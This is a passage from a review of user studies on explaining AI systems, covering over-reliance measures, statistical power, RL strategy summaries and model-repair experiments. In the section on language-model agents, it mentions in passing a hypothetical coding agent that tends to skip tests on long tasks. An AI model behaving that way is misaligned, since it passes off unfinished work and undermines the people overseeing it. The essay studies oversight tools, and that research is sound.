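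The simple formula defines over-reliance too broadly. When the model wrongly advises refusal, the formula counts the officer as over-relying even if she would have refused anyway. Researchers can separate such cases by asking for a decision before the advice appears and a final one afterwards. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of the 22 studies in their review used this sequence.

Recording the person's decision before and after the advice allows two further measures, which Raees and Papangelis trace to Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is the share of files on which the person switched to the advice, counting only files where she was initially wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share on which she kept her own decision, counting only files where she was initially right and the advice was wrong. An officer who switched on 7 of 10 files of the first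 kind and kept her decision on 2 of 5 of the second would score 0.7 and 0.4. An explanation that only makes people more likely to follow advice, right or wrong, raises the first score and lowers the second.

The sequence has a drawback, because an officer who has to decide first may think harder than she would in normal work. Results are also hard to compare across studies. Raees and Papangelis's formula for over-reliance counts only correct initial decisions changed to wrong ones, as a share of all initial disagreements with the AI.

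### Following the AI and deciding well

Take again the 100 yes/no files on which the model's advice is right 80 times, and suppose three groups decide them. If people follow a share *a* of the right advice and a share *b* of the wrong advice, their number of correct decisions is

80*a* + 20(1 − *b*).

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
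| Score only | 95% | 80% | 92.0 | 80.0 |
| Persuasive display | 98% | 95% | 97.4 | 79.4 |
| Informative display | 90% | 50% | 82.0 | 82.0 |

People with the persuasive display follow the AI most often but make the worst decisions. A study that measured only agreement with the AI would rank the displays in the reverse of their order by decision quality, and a trust questionnaire might well do the same.

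Users of the informative display make four fewer correct decisions when the advice is right, because they reject more of it, but six more when the advice is wrong. Right advice is four times as common here, so scepticism improves overall accuracy only if accuracy on wrong advice rises by more than four percentage points for each point lost on right advice.

Accuracy can also improve without people getting better at judging the advice. If 80 of 100 recommendations are right and 20 are wrong, a display that makes people follow five percentage points more of each kind adds four correct decisions and loses one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. Its participants received advice based on several types of input, either as one recommendation or broken down by type, and either with or without explanations. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage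 points for the single recommendation and by 3.8 for the broken-down advice. But people corrected wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The paper warns against treating the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Researchers should therefore report results for right and wrong advice separately.

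### How many people a study needs

People make two more correct decisions per 100 with the informative display than with the score alone. In an experiment, each person might decide only 20 cases, 16 with correct advice and 4 with incorrect advice. Chance alone would then spread individual scores with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, so the two-point difference is about 0.3 standard deviations.

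Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. With the usual two-sided 5 per cent threshold for significance, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²,

where d is the difference in standard deviations. The figure 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the power. For d = 0.3, the formula gives about 175 people per group, or 700 for the four-group design. With 15 people per group, a study can reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation.

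Real participants also differ in skill, which widens the spread. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cautiously assumed a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points and planned for 50 people per condition, enough to detect a difference of 8.6 points with a one-sided test. Detecting a difference of two points with the same spread would have taken more than 900 people per condition. One-sided tests need fewer people because they look for a difference in only one direction, but they would miss any harm from showing both parts, and harm is a real possibility when the display is long.

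Many studies are far smaller. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a 2016 finding by Caine that the median user study at leading human-computer interaction venues had 20 participants. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged about 309 people. Split into four groups, a study of that size would have about 77 people per group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. Xuan and colleagues assumed a medium-sized effect, which for two groups would be half a standard deviation, and planned for 53 people in each of six conditions. Such sample sizes are reasonable for comparing an explanation with none, but the effect of adding a second explanation is likely to be smaller.

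Detecting an interaction takes even more people. The interaction combines four group averages, each with its own sampling error, so its variance is twice that of a difference between two groups. Detecting an interaction of 0.3 standard deviations therefore takes about 350 people per group. Interactions also tend to be smaller than the effects that produce them. If the ranking adds 0.3 standard deviations on its own but 0.15 beside the local explanation, the interaction is 0.15 in size, and detecting it takes about 1,400 people per group.

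Testing more outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. A study that tested all seven outcomes in the table at the 5 per cent threshold would have about a 30 per cent chance of at least one false positive if the explanations had no effect and the outcomes were independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to about 0.007. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2021) reports uncorrected p-values of 0.015 and 0.030 from groups of 15, and both are above that threshold. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect, so with seven tests a study needs about 280 people per group, instead of 175, to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Researchers can avoid most of this increase by naming one main outcome before they collect data.

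To show that global and local explanations together beat the better of the two alone, a researcher has to test the pair against each one, because she doesn't know beforehand which will be better. If she makes the claim only when both tests succeed, she doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because requiring both to succeed makes a false claim less likely. This requirement also makes a true claim harder to establish, since 80 per cent power in each test gives less than 80 per cent power to succeed in both.

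A study may find no significant difference between using both parts and using the better part alone even when they do differ, so the bank needs to know how large the difference could still be, given the data. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* planned for this with a non-inferiority test, which checks whether one condition is worse than another by more than a chosen margin, here 10 points. A margin that wide would be of little use to a bank that handles thousands of loans.

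### Other differences between the groups

Even a large study can mislead if the combined display differs from the others in more than its content. The combined display is usually longer, so people may do better because they spend more time on each case. To control for this, a researcher can add filler text to the single-part displays so that all the displays are the same length, or use a placebo that has the form of an explanation but no useful content.

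*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared placebo explanations with useful ones and with none, in groups of 29 to 35 people. It found no significant difference in satisfaction or in how well people thought the explanations worked. Groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so smaller ones may exist. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge an explanation's usefulness by ratings alone.

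Groups can differ in format as well as content. Septon and colleagues, for example, showed videos to groups without the local explanation and still images to groups with it. Interactivity is another common confound. Rong and colleagues conclude that it improves trust, understanding and usability. If only the combined screen lets officers click on a feature or adjust a value, that interactivity may explain its advantage. All four groups should have the same interactive controls wherever possible.

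The choice of cases and participants also affects the result. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that tasks and explanations both vary in how much effort they take. If a file is easy, officers may do well without any explanation, and if checking the explanation takes longer than reading the file, they may ignore it. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used lay people or crowd workers and about a third simulated the AI. A crowd worker who has never assessed a loan may find a list of important factors useful because it teaches her things about lending that an experienced officer already knows.

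Finally, an explanation labelled "global" may not explain how the model works overall. A panel might show that the model is right 80 per cent of the time, or describe the applicants in its training data. Either could help an officer, but neither shows how the model uses income or missed payments. A page of ten explained cases is closer to a global explanation, but the officer still has to work out the general pattern herself. Conversely, people given only local explanations form their own general picture of the model as they work, so by the end of the experiment they differ less from the group given both.

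## Judging the strategy of a game-playing or driving agent

The bank's model scores one file at a time, but an agent that plays a game or drives a car makes a long series of choices, each of which affects the situations it meets next. Researchers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule that determines its action in each situation. Someone judging a driving agent might want to know whether it prioritizes speed over keeping to the right-hand lane, or which of two agents drives better.

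*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts their methods by whether they explain the agent's policy (a global explanation), one sequence of moves, or one action (a local explanation). Nobody can watch an agent in every situation, so one kind of global explanation, the strategy summary, uses a few short clips to represent the agent's overall behaviour.

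### Choosing the clips

HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir published in 2018, fills the summary with moments when the choice of action matters most. It finds them from the agent's own estimates, its Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. The importance of a situation is the gap between the best action and the worst:

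I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) instead used the gap between the best and the second-best action. The two formulas can lead to different clips, as three invented moments on a motorway show.

| Moment | Change lane | Brake | Keep speed | Best − worst | Best − second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 20 | 18 | 21 | 3 | 1 |
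| Lorry ahead, next lane free | 16 | 14 | −4 | 20 | 2 |
| Lorry ahead, next lane blocked | −3 | 8 | −4 | 12 | 11 |

The original formula ranks the free-lane moment first because keeping speed would cause a crash, even though the agent has two good ways to avoid it. The second formula ranks the blocked-lane moment higher because only braking works there. Both formulas rank the empty road low, where the agent may spend most of its time.

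Huber and colleagues changed the formula because their agents played Pacman with nine possible actions, including near-duplicates such as "left" and "up-left". Two of their three agents were clearly biased against certain actions. An agent that rarely tries an action has little basis for estimating that action's value, so the lowest Q-value could be almost arbitrary. But if "left" and "up-left" would both save Pacman and every other action would kill it, the moment looks unimportant under the new formula because the gap between the best two actions is zero.

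Decisive moments also tend to be similar, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV keeps a new moment only if it differs enough from those already chosen or is more important than the one it most resembles. Huber and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of play for each agent and chose five moments, showing each with the ten steps before and after it.

### Explaining a single move

Huber and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to make their saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affected a move. The method starts from the Q-value of the chosen action and works backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share of that value among the neurons that fed it, until every pixel has a share. In most of the layers that process the image, their variant gives a neuron's whole share to its largest contributor, which keeps the highlighted area small.

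Reward decomposition addresses what the agent stands to gain. The designer trains the network with a separate output for each type of reward, and the agent chooses the action with the highest sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the reward types c

Suppose the motorway agent earns rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and being in the right-hand lane. With a lorry ahead and the next lane free, the 16 points expected from changing lanes might consist of 9 for lane changes, 6 for speed and 1 for the right-hand lane. The 14 points expected from braking might consist of 3 for lane changes, 3 for speed and 8 for the right-hand lane. A bar chart of these numbers shows that changing lanes gains more reward for lane changes and speed than it loses for the right-hand lane. A saliency map of the same moment might highlight the lorry and the free lane, but the viewer would have to guess why they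 mattered.

The bars are also more faithful than a saliency map, because the agent adds up these same numbers to choose its move, while a saliency map comes from a separate calculation after training. When Huber and colleagues randomised the network's weights as a sanity check, their maps did change. However, the maps hardly differed between actions, so a viewer could learn which area mattered but not why Pacman turned left instead of right.

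Both kinds of local explanation apply to a particular moment, so someone has to choose which moments to show. Huber and colleagues point out that studies of local explanations often make this choice without treating it as part of the explanation. The "local only" groups in the next two studies therefore saw local explanations of randomly sampled moments, and the "neither" groups saw randomly sampled moments without them.

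### Strategy summaries with saliency maps

Huber and colleagues trained three Pacman agents. One received the game's normal rewards, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, which briefly let Pacman eat ghosts, and one received an extra penalty whenever a ghost caught it. They recruited 133 people online and assigned them to the four groups of the two-by-two design, with 33 or 34 people in each. They showed the maps as green highlighting on the clips and covered the game score.

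In the first task, people picked up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in their own words. Two of the researchers had set the scores for each answer in advance. In the second task, people saw summaries of two agents and chose the one they wanted to play on their behalf, earning a 10-cent bonus if they picked the better player. Huber and colleagues treated this choice as a measure of appropriate trust. People also rated their satisfaction after each task. The researchers excluded five people from the analysis of the first task and eleven from the second because they had not watched enough of the videos.

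| Average result | Random clips | Random clips + maps | HIGHLIGHTS | HIGHLIGHTS + maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for choosing objects, all three agents | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Better agent chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction after the first task, out of 5 | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

The choice of clips made the largest difference. HIGHLIGHTS raised the object score both with maps (p = 0.00003) and without them (p = 0.008), and it raised satisfaction in the first task in both cases. It also helped people without maps choose the better agent (p = 0.014). With random clips alone, they were right 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Among people with maps, neither the gain from HIGHLIGHTS in choosing agents (p = 0.18) nor the difference in satisfaction after that task was statistically significant.

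Adding maps to HIGHLIGHTS barely changed the results in the table. The object score rose by 0.05 (p = 0.51), the share of correct choices rose by one percentage point (p = 0.31), and satisfaction fell slightly. With random clips, maps may have helped people choose an agent (p = 0.062), but they halved the object score. The p-value for that score was 0.965 because the test was one-sided and could detect only improvement. A test for harm would have given about 0.035, although nobody had planned one.

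These results do not rule out a benefit from adding maps to HIGHLIGHTS. With about 33 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of around 0.7 standard deviations or more. The published intervals are consistent with a true effect of maps on the object score anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.8 points, compared with the full point that HIGHLIGHTS added without maps.

The written descriptions offer the best evidence for combining HIGHLIGHTS with maps. People who saw both scored 2.13, compared with 1.50 for HIGHLIGHTS alone (p = 0.088). Most of the gain came from people noticing that the agents responded mainly to the area around Pacman. This was correct and hard to see from the clips, but the green highlighting showed it directly. Because the scoring gave a point for it with every agent, people could raise their scores without understanding how the three strategies differed.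 They learned more about the agents' goals from the HIGHLIGHTS clips.

Maps were unlikely to reveal the differences in this experiment, because the agents had different rewards but did not seem to use noticeably different parts of the screen. An earlier study, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), suggests that maps can help when the problem is which part of the screen an agent uses. In that study, 31 students watched two agents play Breakout, a bat-and-ball game. One agent had learned to depend on hint pixels in the image. Without maps, 67.7 per cent of the students thought this agent used mainly the ball; with maps, the same percentage identified the hint pixels. The students watched the videos without maps first, so the second viewing may account for some of the change, although the maps did highlight the hint pixels directly.

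Many people in the Pacman study also seemed to ignore or misread the maps. Fewer than one in three of their justifications mentioned the green highlighting. In pilot studies, some thought an agent with highlights spread across the screen was good because it considered more information, but that agent had not yet learned what was important. Seventeen people with AI training took part in the second task. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS with maps chose correctly 2.5 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.6 for HIGHLIGHTS alone. Each group had only four or five of these people, so the result only justifies testing experts separately.

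Later accounts of the study are often more favourable to the combination than these numbers are. Septon and colleagues call the results promising, though they add that users found the maps hard to interpret. Shefin, Le and colleagues (2024) write in *xSRL* that integrating strategy summaries with saliency maps "has shown promise", but they cite a different paper by Huber, a benchmark of saliency methods. The strongest claim is in the 2021 paper itself, which concludes in favour of combining the two because people who saw both "received the highest scores". Those people did have the highest averages in both tasks, but their lead over people who saw only HIGHLIGHTS was tiny except in the written descriptions, and it was not statistically significant anywhere. Huber, Weitz and colleagues were more careful in the short version they published in 2022, *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*,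 which reports "mixed results" for the maps and only a trend in favour of the combination.

### Strategy summaries with reward decomposition

Septon and colleagues, a team that included three of the same researchers, used reward decomposition instead of the maps. They ran one experiment with driving agents on a simulated highway and another with Pacman agents. Each experiment began with 164 people. After excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, the researchers kept 127 in the highway experiment and 159 in the Pacman experiment. Participants saw eight scenes per agent on the highway and five in Pacman.

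For every pair of rewards, people said which one the agent preferred, or whether it was indifferent. For example, they judged whether a highway-driving agent preferred speeding up to changing lanes. The outcome was the share of comparisons they got right. Random guessing among the three answers would get a third right.

| Comparison | Highway | Pacman |
|---|---|---|
| Both better than neither | p = 0.014 | p < 0.001 |
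| Both better than HIGHLIGHTS alone | p = 0.018 | p < 0.001 |
| Both better than reward decomposition alone | Not significant | Not significant |
| Reward decomposition alone better than neither | p = 0.014 | p < 0.001 |
| HIGHLIGHTS alone better than neither | Not significant | p = 0.002 |

In both environments, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS and reward decomposition together did better than people who saw neither explanation or HIGHLIGHTS alone. But they did only about as well as people who saw the reward decomposition bars beside randomly sampled scenes instead of decisive ones. Across all the agents, there was no evidence that the global explanation added anything to the local one. Without the group that saw reward decomposition alone, the study would have looked like a clear success for pairing the two.

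Septon and colleagues argue that combining global and local explanations did help in the harder cases, where an agent's preferences were close in strength. Their main example is a highway agent called Fast and Furious, which received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. In Pacman, the difficult agent slightly preferred blue ghosts to normal pills.

| Group | Highway success rate | 95% interval | Pacman success rate |
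|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.55 | 0.41–0.69 | 0.31 |
| Reward decomposition alone | 0.44 | 0.34–0.54 | 0.20 |
| HIGHLIGHTS alone | 0.26 | 0.10–0.42 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.03–0.33 | 0.12 |

On the highway, the intervals for the pair and for reward decomposition alone overlap widely. Combining the intervals gives a difference of 0.11, with an interval from about −0.06 to 0.28, so the pair could be much better or slightly worse. In Pacman, the pair did about as well as HIGHLIGHTS, the better single part. Septon and colleagues drew attention to these cases after finding no overall difference, and with seven agents across the two experiments, a favourable result for one or two could easily be chance. The highway case does not establish a benefit, but it is worth testing in a new experiment with many close preferences.

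The display format also complicates the comparison, because the groups with the bars saw still images and the others saw videos. Videos show what the agent does next, but still images leave more time to think. Comparing the combined explanations with reward decomposition alone is fairer, since both groups saw stills. But this comparison shows only that stills of decisive moments added little to the bars. Showing the bars beside video clips of such moments might produce a different result.

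Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well, because people had to rank the rewards and the bars showed them. One participant explained that the graph "clearly shows the preference for normal pills". Seeing how the agent behaves would matter more for a different question, such as whether it would brake for a car cutting in.

Satisfaction was a poor guide to these results. In the highway task, it did not differ between groups. In Pacman, people given neither explanation rated their satisfaction at 4.93 out of 7. Those given one or both rated it between 5.34 and 5.39, even though people with the bars understood the agents much better than people with only HIGHLIGHTS.

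### Other ways of combining explanations

Adding a second local explanation can help where adding a global one did not. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* combined reward decomposition with COViz, which shows what would have followed if the agent had chosen another action. People who saw both identified 64 per cent of the agents' preferences correctly, compared with 45 per cent for reward decomposition alone, and did significantly better than people who saw only COViz. One likely reason is that the two explanations give different information about the same moment. In a second experiment, however, where people tried all three displays, 53 per cent ranked the combination last.

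Even when an explanation improves people's understanding of agents, it may not help them choose between them. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested altered game images that would have led a Pacman agent to act differently. These images helped people describe the agents' strategies but not pick the right agent for a given purpose. The paper also compares scores across studies. People scored 37 per cent of the maximum in Huber and colleagues' understanding task, 50 per cent with the paper's own explanations and 60 per cent with reward decomposition. The tasks differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods.

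Shefin and colleagues tested a combination of global and local explanations on agents that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Their global explanation is a graph in which each node is a group of similar situations and each arrow is an action. Their local explanation gives two estimates for a single moment, the reward the agent expects from the task and its risk of breaking a safety rule. The combined display, xSRL, averages these estimates over all the situations in a node, adds the averages to the graph, and marks whether each action served the task or safety. The person therefore sees a more detailed global explanation but no longer sees the estimates for a single moment.

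The study had 270 participants, 90 for each type of display. They watched an agent under attack, once without a safety mechanism and once with one, and answered questions about what it would do, why, and whether it would succeed.

| Correct answers | Local | Global | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents without a safety mechanism | 48.1% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Agents with a safety mechanism | 68.9% | 73.7% | 77.4% |
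| Safer of two agents identified, average | 70.0% | 84.4% | 81.1% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the results confirm the advantage of combining the explanations, but they report no significance tests. The combined explanations tied with the global explanation alone on unprotected agents and scored 3.7 percentage points higher on protected ones. With 90 people answering three questions each, that is 209 correct answers out of 270 against 199. Even if all the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three. When people were asked which of two agents was safer, they did slightly better with the global explanation alone than with both.

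For one type of protected agent, the paper reports accuracy of 40.2 per cent with the global explanation alone and 78.9 per cent with the global and local explanations together. The 40.2 is probably a mistake, which makes the combination look much stronger than it should. The published average for the global explanation across the three agents is 73.7 per cent, which is possible only if the figure for this agent is about 67.8.

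The graphs were also not very faithful to the agents' behaviour. They predicted a protected agent's real action only 32 to 34 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for an agent that nobody attacked. People who saw the combined display nonetheless answered 81.1 per cent of the questions about one of the protected agents correctly. They may have understood its general aim without being able to predict its moves, or they may have learned most of what they needed from the videos.

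### Recent studies and language-model agents

Work from 2025 and 2026 does not change this picture much, partly because it seldom tests global and local explanations together. *From Actions to Words* (2025) compared two kinds of global explanation, text summaries of each agent's behaviour written by a language model and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. People preferred the summaries and identified agents equally well or better with them. This could matter for future global and local pairings, since text can state a pattern that a viewer would have to infer from five clips. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) compared four explanation methods, including a saliency map, by asking people to identify a Pacman agent's goal.

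Other projects built both kinds of explanation but evaluated them separately. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested its summaries of teams of agents on 20 people and its answers to specific queries on 21 others. In *CausalXRL* (2026), experts rated a global graph of causes at 4.50 for helping them understand the agents and 3.75 for containing enough information. They rated the local models at 4.63 and 4.38, respectively. One expert wanted the global graph to show the direction of each cause's effect, but accepted that an aggregated effect could mislead. These ratings do not measure whether seeing both kinds of explanation would have helped anyone predict or judge an agent.

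Agents built on language models raise the same question. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and the record of those steps is too long for most people to read, so designers add an overview to the detailed record. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), users of such a display typically started in the chat panel, used the task overview to find the relevant part of the run and then inspected its steps. Huber and colleagues proposed a similar order after their experiment, with a strategy summary first and saliency maps only on request.

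A global explanation describes an agent's habits, for example that it tends to skip the tests when a task runs long. An overview of one run describes only what the agent did on that task, perhaps that it edited four files and ran the tests twice, so even a good overview gives the user little idea of how the agent will behave in later runs.

Overviews can help people find errors in a run. *DiLLS* (2026) gave people a layered summary of a system of several language-model agents and a fixed time to look for failures. They found 3.67 failures on average, more than with the baseline display. They also agreed more with one another. With the summary, 58 per cent of the failures were found by all three people who reviewed the case, compared with 20 per cent with the baseline. The study compared the whole tool with the baseline, so it doesn't separate the value of the overview from that of the layers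 beneath it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors when they saw an ordinary list of steps. The researchers then designed a display that used a higher-level specification of the task to guide people through the detail. According to a summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the display raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. Many participants in the controlled study had used the browser to do the task themselves, so they could check the agent without relying on the display. People who delegate a task to save time will often skip that check, and extra confidence without matching accuracy could make mistakes more likely for them.

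## Correcting a recommender and finding faults in a model

The bank's officer can overrule advice she disagrees with, but someone also has to fix the model that gave it. That person needs to find out what is wrong, decide what to change and check whether the change helped.

### A recommender for research papers

Radensky, Downey and colleagues tested whether global and local explanations help people correct a recommender system, software that picks items a user may want. The system in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, called Semantic Sanity, builds a feed of computer-science papers from a few examples the user chooses. Its model is linear. Each term t, a word or two-word phrase, has a weight w(t), and a paper's score is

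score = Σ w(t) × x(t),

where x(t) is high if the term is frequent in that paper but rare in others. The global explanation lists the 80 terms with the highest weights. The local explanation for a paper shows the two to four terms with the highest products w(t) × x(t). Users can raise or lower the weight of any term they see.

Suppose a user wants papers about misinformation, and the feed scores one about election rumours.

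| Term | Weight | Value in this paper | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| misinformation | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| covid | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| election | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

The local explanation shows "election" and "misinformation" but not "covid", because the paper does not contain that term. Yet the heavy weight on "covid" makes this paper rank below others about the pandemic. The user can see that weight only in the global list.

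In an exploratory study, 30 researchers had up to 15 minutes to make a feed as relevant as possible. Half used one version with only the global explanation and another with only local ones, in random order. The other half used a version with both, and no one used a version without explanations.

People who had both kinds of explanation were more confident that they could say how the system should change than people who had only the global explanation (p = 0.015) or only local ones (p = 0.030). They were rating their own ability, and nobody checked whether the changes they had in mind would have improved the feed. The study involved about two dozen statistical tests, and none of the three results with p < 0.05 remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

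The log of mouse clicks is another reason for doubt. People with both explanations opened a local one only 2.7 times on average, compared with 9.3 times for people who had only local explanations. Nine of the 30 participants said they had forgotten the local explanations or rarely used them, while only one said this of the global list. The layout probably contributed, because the combined version put both explanations in one sidebar and let people open local ones only one at a time. On average, the combined group differed from the global-only group by fewer than three glances at a handful of terms, which seems too little to explain a large difference in understanding.

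The remaining low p-value concerned the content of the local explanations. The designers had added some randomness to them so that users would see more terms to adjust. People who also had the global list wanted less of this variety and more of the highest-rated terms (p = 0.038). They may have wanted the local explanation simply to be accurate, since they could already adjust the model from the list. If the result holds up, the best local explanation depends on what else users are shown with it.

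Radensky and colleagues then ran a controlled study, again with 30 researchers, to confirm the main finding. This time the team chose the feeds and separated the two explanations on the screen. Participants judged which of six recommended papers were irrelevant and said how sure they were. They also predicted how the system would rank three papers, one of which was relevant but scored badly, and rated how well they could explain what to update. None of the planned comparisons was significant, so the study did not confirm the main finding.

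The exploratory result was a hypothesis, and its first test did not support it. The second explanation may still have been useful. The rating question had slightly different wording, the participants had not chosen the topics, and researchers can often judge a paper from its title. The groups were also too small to detect a moderate effect.

An unplanned analysis found differences in speed on one of the two feeds, which was about misinformation on social media. People with both explanations took longer to judge the six papers than people with only the global explanation (p = 0.020) or only local ones (p = 0.045). They also took longer than the global-only group to predict the ranking (p = 0.018). This feed's model gave too much weight to "covid", which was easy to see in the global list. The differences did not appear on the other feed, about educational technology for diverse users. Its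 model leaned too heavily on terms such as "cultural" and missed papers on gender, a fault that was harder to see in the list. These results come from 22 people and were not corrected for multiple tests, and a follow-up with time limits did not confirm them.

Later readers could easily get a rosier impression from Rong and colleagues' survey of user studies, where they write that the results "provide evidence that both are better than either alone". They do not mention that the evidence was a self-rating, that it was not significant after correction for multiple tests, or that the controlled study did not reproduce it. The original paper encouraged this reading by concluding that providing both "ensures users reach the best understanding" of how the recommender can improve. It also cites Huber and colleagues' equally inconclusive Pacman experiment as a similar result, which can make two weak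 findings look like a pattern.

### Repairing a model through its training data

A larger experiment found a stronger advantage for a combined display, but that display combined different things. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked nurses, paramedics and other health workers to improve a model that predicts diabetes by changing its training data. Participants could drop a variable, exclude a range of values or accept automatic corrections, and the system retrained the model after each change.

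One group saw a data-centric explanation, which describes the training data. It showed the distribution of each variable, warned of extreme values and rated the overall quality of the data. Another group saw a model-centric explanation, which describes how the model uses its features. It ranked the variables by SHAP values and listed rules that approximated the predictions. The hybrid group saw both explanations. All of these displays were global, so nobody saw an explanation of an individual patient's prediction. EXMOS therefore does not test whether global and local explanations work better together.

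The study shows how much a combined display can help with repair. The data came from 768 women and contained many suspicious zeros and outliers. The model's test accuracy started at 80 per cent, and participants had 15 minutes to raise it. Of the 70 people who completed the study, 25 used the data-centric display, 27 the model-centric one and 18 the hybrid.

The paper reports no effect sizes, but a simple one can be calculated from its test statistics. The Mann–Whitney test compares every member of one group with every member of the other and counts who scored higher. The hybrid and data-centric groups form 18 × 25 = 450 such pairs. The hybrid user ended with the more accurate model in 307.5 of these pairs (68 per cent), counting ties as half. If the displays had no effect, the figure would be about 50 per cent.

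| Outcome | Measure | Hybrid higher than data-centric | Hybrid higher than model-centric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model improvement | Test accuracy after the task | 68% of pairs | 78% of pairs |
| Workload | NASA-TLX questionnaire | 76% of pairs | 80% of pairs |
| Understanding | Test of knowledge, and a self-rating | Close to 50% | Close to 50% |
| Trust | Seven-point ratings | Close to 50% | Close to 50% |

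The hybrid display helped people produce more accurate models, but they found it considerably more work. It did not measurably change their trust in the system or their understanding of it. Bhattacharya and colleagues infer that the extra work harms neither, but the hybrid group had only 18 people, so the study could have missed a small or moderate decline in either.

The hybrid display's advantage over the model-centric display is convincing (p = 0.001), but a hospital choosing a display would care more about how it compares with the data-centric one, which appears to be the better of the two parts. The paper reports p = 0.004 for that comparison, against a threshold of 0.0167 that allows for three comparisons, but its test statistic and group sizes give a p-value of about 0.04. The paper may also have swapped the sizes of the data-centric and model-centric groups. It reports that 59.25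 per cent of the data-centric group and 40 per cent of the model-centric group improved the model. These percentages equal 16 out of 27 and 10 out of 25, but the paper gives the two group sizes the other way round. Swapping them gives a p-value of about 0.02. The hybrid display probably did help more than either part alone, but the evidence that it beat the data-centric display is much weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

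Unequal dropout may also have helped the hybrid group. The researchers randomly assigned 92 people to three groups, then excluded 22 who left questions unanswered or did not finish the task. The paper does not give the original group sizes. If about 31 people started in each group, the hybrid group lost about 13 and the other two lost about six and four. The hybrid group's results would then leave out people who gave up on the most demanding display, and those who remained may have been more patient or skilled.

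Some of the gain in accuracy may also be luck. Participants could see the test accuracy after each change and had instructions to keep the settings that gave the highest figure. If the researchers held out a fifth of the 768 records for testing, one percentage point was one or two patients, so someone who tried enough settings would find a small gain by chance. This affected all three groups and does not explain the difference between them, but a hospital would want to check the repaired models on new patients.

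Bhattacharya and colleagues also interviewed 30 other health workers, ten for each display. Sixteen said that model-centric explanations alone were insufficient or gave them nothing to act on. Nurses already had views about which variables matter in diabetes, and a ranking of variables did not show which records were faulty. This may be particular to the task, because cleaning up data favours a display that points to bad data, much as ranking an agent's rewards favoured the reward bars. Eleven of the 30 wanted local explanations as well, for example to plan care for a particular patient, and Bhattacharya and colleagues intend to test the combination.

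### Choosing and repairing classifiers from selected cases

Eight years before EXMOS, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people without technical training to repair a model from local explanations alone. The model sorted posts from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94 per cent of held-out posts, but often for reasons unrelated to either subject. The word "Posting", which is part of the message header, appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the model's accuracy was only 57.3 per cent.

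Each explanation listed the words that had counted most for one post, so a general picture had to come from reading several of them. To choose which ones to show, Ribeiro and colleagues used their selection procedure, SP-LIME. For text, the importance of word j is

I(j) = √( Σ |W(i, j)| ),

where W(i, j) is the word's weight in the explanation of post i, and the sum runs over all posts. The value of a set of posts is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. The procedure picks the most valuable post, then repeatedly adds the one that raises the total most.

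In an example with four posts, every listed word has a weight of 1. The explanations of posts 1 and 2 both list "Posting" and "Host", post 3 has "Posting" and "God", and post 4 has "church" and "Bible". "Posting" appears three times, so its importance is √3, or about 1.7. "Host" has an importance of 1.4, and the other words have 1 each. The procedure first picks post 1, which is worth 3.1. It then picks post 4, which adds 2, because post 3 would add only 1 for "God" and post 2 would add nothing. A reader with time for two posts sees four of the five words, while a random pair might show her only "Posting" and "Host".

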